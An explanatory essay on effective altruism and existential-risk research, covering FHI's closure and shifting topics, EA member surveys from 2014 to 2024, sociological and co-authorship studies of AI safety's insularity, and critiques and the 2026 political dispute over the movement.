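Bostrom now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded. According to the forum post *Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"*, the initiative became a registered company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed. The post names Toby Newberry, who estimated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid detection, as the company's director. Besides his paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom has recently written working papers on governing advanced AI through international investment and on how AI might fit into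 a "cosmic host", according to Longterm Wiki.

The network remains small. In the superintelligence paper, Bostrom thanks ten people for comments, and nine of them work at Forethought or have written for it. The tenth is Sandberg, who has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Close colleagues can improve one another's arguments but are less likely than outsiders to notice assumptions they all share.

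### The topics that faded

Human enhancement was FHI's main subject in its early years, but the institute began to wind down that work around 2010. Sandberg says it did so because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and because the technology seemed likely to matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

Nanotechnology's decline was more surprising, since it had come first in Bostrom's 2002 ranking and level with AI as a cause of extinction in FHI's 2008 survey. FHI's closing list of key papers has sections on AI, biological risk and human enhancement, but none on nanotechnology. Drexler published a book on nanotechnology in 2013, then turned increasingly to AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence without a single system pursuing its own goals. Karnofsky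 had made a similar suggestion about "tool" AI in 2012.

The 2008 estimates run to 2100, so the lack of a nanotechnology disaster so far does not refute them. Sandberg thinks progress in AI and protein engineering could make the subject important again. But a donor who had given everything to work on the top-ranked danger in 2002 would have funded research on machines that still don't exist. The early researchers were much less reliable at ranking individual technologies than their precise percentages implied. Their broader judgement, that new technology is more dangerous than natural hazards, has held up better, and later work on humanity's survival record supports it.

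Funding may also have influenced which topics researchers kept studying. The European Union had paid for much of the work on enhancement, and donors later gave large sums for AI. But the researchers seem to have changed their priorities before the funding changed. Bostrom's AI chapter outgrew his book in 2009 and FHI hired its first technical safety researcher in 2011, several years before the large AI grants.

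## What member surveys, outside studies and critics say about the movement

In May 2014 a team from two small organisations put a questionnaire online to find out who effective altruists were. Of the 2,408 people who opened it, 1,146 said whether they considered themselves effective altruists, and 813 of those said they did. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) asked which causes these people supported and let them choose several.

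Ten years later, Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, reported about 1,850 answers to a stricter question, which asked respondents to rate each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority.

| Cause | Supported it, 2014 | Rated it a top or near-top priority, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty and health | 71% | About 70% |
| Risks from AI | 41% | About 70% |
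| Animal welfare | 36% | About 55% |
| Environment (2014) or climate change (2024) | 39% | 35% |

Supporting a cause is easier than calling it a near-top priority, so the table probably understates how much AI and animal welfare have gained among respondents. Poverty has kept its support but no longer leads. In 2024, 35% of respondents gave the highest rating to AI and 30% to global health.

Pedersen and Moss also asked whether the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral because respondents were split between agreeing and disagreeing. Many respondents therefore did not share Bostrom's and Beckstead's main conclusion. Those who agreed with it rated AI higher, as did those who thought the movement should not defer to mainstream experts.

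A reader suggested that many respondents worry about AI because they expect trouble within ten years. The survey team answered that people who rated AI highly wanted to give almost twice as much to "longtermist" causes. But the questionnaire included global catastrophic risks in that category, so someone worried only about people alive today could have chosen it.

### Who answers the surveys

Surveys can't draw a random sample of effective altruists because nobody has a list of them. Of the 813 effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. The organisers had advertised the survey there but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, and warned that this might have inflated LessWrong's share.

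The people who answer the surveys are also unusually committed. *EA Survey 2019*, by Rethink Priorities, the research group that analyses the surveys, estimated that the survey reached about 40% of highly engaged members. In a poll at three of the movement's central organisations, 11 of 28 staff said they had taken it. It had reached about 40% of active EA Forum users and 43% of regular attendees of local groups. Since 926 highly engaged members had answered, the estimate implies that there were about 2,315 worldwide.

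The share of moderately engaged members who took the survey was a guess. If it was 30%, the whole community had about 4,800 members, and if it was 10%, about 9,600. The central estimate was 6,500.

This uncertainty can change the results. In 2024 respondents wanted, on average, to spend 37% of the movement's resources on people alive today and 35% on longtermist causes. The averages were 30% and 39% among highly engaged respondents, and 46% and 30% among less engaged ones. If the survey reaches only 10% of moderately engaged members, then highly engaged people make up about 24% of the community. The overall averages then become 42% and 32%, and the lead for people alive today grows from 2 percentage points to 10.

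Reweighting survey responses cannot correct for people who have left the movement. About 40% fewer people took the survey in 2024 than in 2022, the year FTX collapsed, so some of the change in average opinion may come from people leaving.

### What sociologists found

Members of the movement ran these surveys, while outsiders have mostly used interviews and observation. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three projects, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. The projects included 217 interviews in total with scientists, officials, charity workers and effective altruists.

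They argue that people in the movement who rank causes are not only measuring them but also claiming, without professional training, the authority to set priorities in someone else's field. For example, campaigners had coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to set those diseases apart from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted far more money. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics, put all of them in one category in a 2015 report for Giving What We Can, because the better-known three were still underfunded compared with other illnesses. One interviewee said that among the people who first championed each cause, "everybody is self-taught".

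Specialists had mixed feelings about the movement. A scientist working on cultured meat disliked its "dogmatic thinking" but thought the money it brought had been good. Members also had doubts, and one called very large expected values "magic numbers".

The AI interviews give direct evidence that the philosophy influenced careers. A graduate student had rejected the arguments about AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which led him to give more weight to the welfare of future people. A computer science professor avoided the subject because he expected to lose his funding and be unable to support his students. At the time, donors from the movement were funding work that ordinary academic funding discouraged.

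Interviews like these show that such experiences exist, but not how common they are. Taillandier and colleagues also wrongly credit the charity Cochrane with finding the deworming errors that GiveWell uncovered.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety field recruits people and produces knowledge. They argued that its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions reinforce one another. In their illustration, a student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career after discussions about doing the most good, takes a job building language models, and then keeps up with safety research on the same community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues thought that money from FTX had greatly widened the community's reach in 2022. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety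 and Alignment Research*, summarises them as finding close-knit networks, shared jargon and a small group with outsized influence on policy.

Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth but do not compare it with similar ones. This makes it hard to say how unusual AI safety is, since economists also train their successors, share a vocabulary and judge one another's papers. The career path that Ahmed and colleagues describe is real, but it would look similar whether the field's ideas were right or wrong.

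A better test of insularity is whether anyone outside a research team checks its results. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. This was a small pilot, which he coded alone and without a comparison sample from other AI research. The result fits the view in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

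### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured insularity on a larger scale by mapping who had co-authored papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within one field to 91%, so contact between the fields depends heavily on a few people.

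The same data also make the divide look less complete. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work containing keywords from both fields. Safety research is also no longer tiny, since 9,634 authors had written only about safety, more than Rethink Priorities' central estimate for the whole effective altruism community in 2019. Most of these researchers probably have no connection to the movement. The close-knit community described by Ahmed and colleagues is therefore only part of the field now called safety research.

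### Where the ideas came from

Historians disagree about where to begin the history of existential risk research. Thomas Moynihan, in *X-Risk* (2020), goes back to the Enlightenment and argues that people could not take human extinction seriously while they assumed that nature would always replace whatever it lost, or that other worlds were full of minds like ours. Simon Beard and Émile Torres, in a 2020 history of the field, concentrate on the previous two decades and divide them into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist, the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism, and the third draws on a wider range of ethical views and studies how risks interact across global systems. On their account, a researcher can now work on existential risk without sharing Bostrom's picture of a good future.

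Torres later took a much more hostile view. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that this "bundle" descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. Their paper and Ahmed and colleagues' appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* features interviews with contributors to both papers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the field's culture to cybernetics as well as transhumanism.

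The founders' links to the Extropians and FHI's early work on enhancement support the transhumanist part of this history. One FHI researcher told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The link to eugenics is less direct and runs partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Defenders of enhancement reply that letting people choose a treatment is morally different from a state deciding who may have children. The history also fits some parts of the movement badly. Transhumanism had little influence on Singer's essay on famine, the randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes or GiveWell's spreadsheets, and Schell and Sagan reached their conclusions about extinction through the nuclear debate.

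This history can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, because that depends on how AI systems behave and what people do with them, not on where the forecast came from. But it can help readers find assumptions that the researchers took for granted. Bostrom, for example, counted a contented society that never became "posthuman" as an existential disaster. Rejecting the transhumanist ideal is a good reason to drop that item from his list, but not to drop extinction.

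Gebru and Torres also argued that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, and should build systems with a defined purpose instead. This argument doesn't depend on their claims about origins. Many AI safety researchers share the worry about testing, and Karnofsky and Drexler had also argued for narrower systems.

### Narrow assumptions and concentrated money

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that its most influential work relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They objected that few people hold all three views, yet the field's definitions and priorities affected everyone. They wanted researchers to keep the study of extinction separate from any vision of utopia, and to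 involve a much wider public in deciding which risks to accept. When the paper appeared, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately feared that people who criticised the movement's central figures would lose their funding.

The survey results support part of this complaint. In 2024, 69% of respondents were men and 75% were white, and nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. A narrow group can still calculate the risk from asteroids correctly, but it is in a worse position to decide what humanity's "potential" consists of, because that is a question of values.

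One reply is that Beckstead, and later Greaves and MacAskill, argued for the main conclusion without relying on total utilitarianism. Another is that the network has supported its own critics. Thorstad wrote some of the most damaging objections to the extinction calculations while working at the Global Priorities Institute. But he had a post at Oxford, so his case is weak evidence that a junior researcher who depends on one funder would feel free to do the same.

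The funding has since become less concentrated, at least for AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study posted on LessWrong, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Investors also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. This weakens the complaint about AI safety today, though not about the years in which its ideas took shape. The complaint still applies to macrostrategy, which continues to depend on a few donors.

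### From poverty to AI

Some critics say that the movement attracts people with appeals about malaria nets and drowning children, then steers them towards AI. Many members have indeed moved in that direction. In the section on causes in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future, with each group making up nearly a quarter of all respondents.

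The gap between less engaged and highly engaged members also fits the charge. In the 2022 survey, reported in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the leaders' shift towards existential risk could feel "out of touch" with the rest of the community. *New data suggests the leaders’ priorities represent the core* disputes this, arguing from the 2019 survey that leaders' priorities match those of the most engaged half of members fairly well. But leaders help decide which jobs, grants and events exist, and so help determine who stays and becomes highly engaged.

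The surveys can't show whether engagement changes people's minds or whether people who care about poverty gradually leave. They also don't show that anyone set out to deceive. Ord already took existential risk seriously when he co-founded Giving What We Can, and MacAskill and Karnofsky came to that view later. Taillandier and colleagues attribute the changing priorities to continuing struggles inside the movement and see no clean switch from one cause to the other.

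Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the movement's usual answer in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He agreed that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. The recent grant for malaria nets in the Congo is consistent with that. His answer covers donations better than careers, because 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to advanced AI in 2025, and a graduate who asks it how to do the most good will hear a lot about AI.

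### The dispute of autumn 2026

In 2026 the American government began attacking the movement. According to The New Republic, this started when the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", apparently unprompted. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. The secretary of war spoke of "defective altruism", and a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, said that organisations linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation.

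Sacks is right that people in this network fund one another and want more regulation, as the grant records and Ahmed and colleagues' study show. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers also found that worry about AI safety extends well beyond the movement.

The memo's line about shrimp has some basis, since a number of effective altruists work on shrimp welfare. Respondents in 2024 wanted to spend about a quarter of the movement's resources on animals and most of the rest on present or future people.

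The New Republic criticised the movement from the left, arguing that it gives the very rich a moral excuse to accumulate wealth and power, and that comparing everything with malaria nets makes local charity look immoral. In its example, a programme that helps former prisoners find work costs $10,000 a week, which could save "as many as eight lives" if spent on nets. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life, the money would save about two. The dilemma remains even with the lower figure. The article's objection to weighing one group against another also applies to any health service with a fixed budget.

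The Economist called the movement "admirable, but dangerous" in a cover editorial, which Hindustan Times also published as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. It praised the movement's charitable work and early warnings about AI, and dismissed the cult accusations as too crude. It also thought that effective altruists had probably sped up AI by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, which then competed with each other.

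The leader's philosophical objection was that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake. Its examples were the conclusions that insects matter more in total than people and that trillions of barely worthwhile lives are better than billions of good ones. The leader acknowledged that only some effective altruists hold such views. In the 2024 survey, respondents were on average mildly sceptical that most of the future's value lies in digital minds. The leader also warned that nobody can reliably weigh sums involving trillions of people, as Karnofsky had argued in 2011.

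The Economist's political objection is harder to answer. Effective altruists fear a powerful machine that pursues one mistaken goal, and The Economist saw the same danger in a small group that controls AI and trusts no one else with it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that it is good for the movement to have no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes goes untold. Robinson said that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that the movement should explain itself better. He welcomed the attention and pointed to strong attendance at a conference in New York in October. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the movement is a cult, but they don't address the concern about power. A movement without a leader can still include the handful of people who run an AI company, and it has no way to hold them to account.
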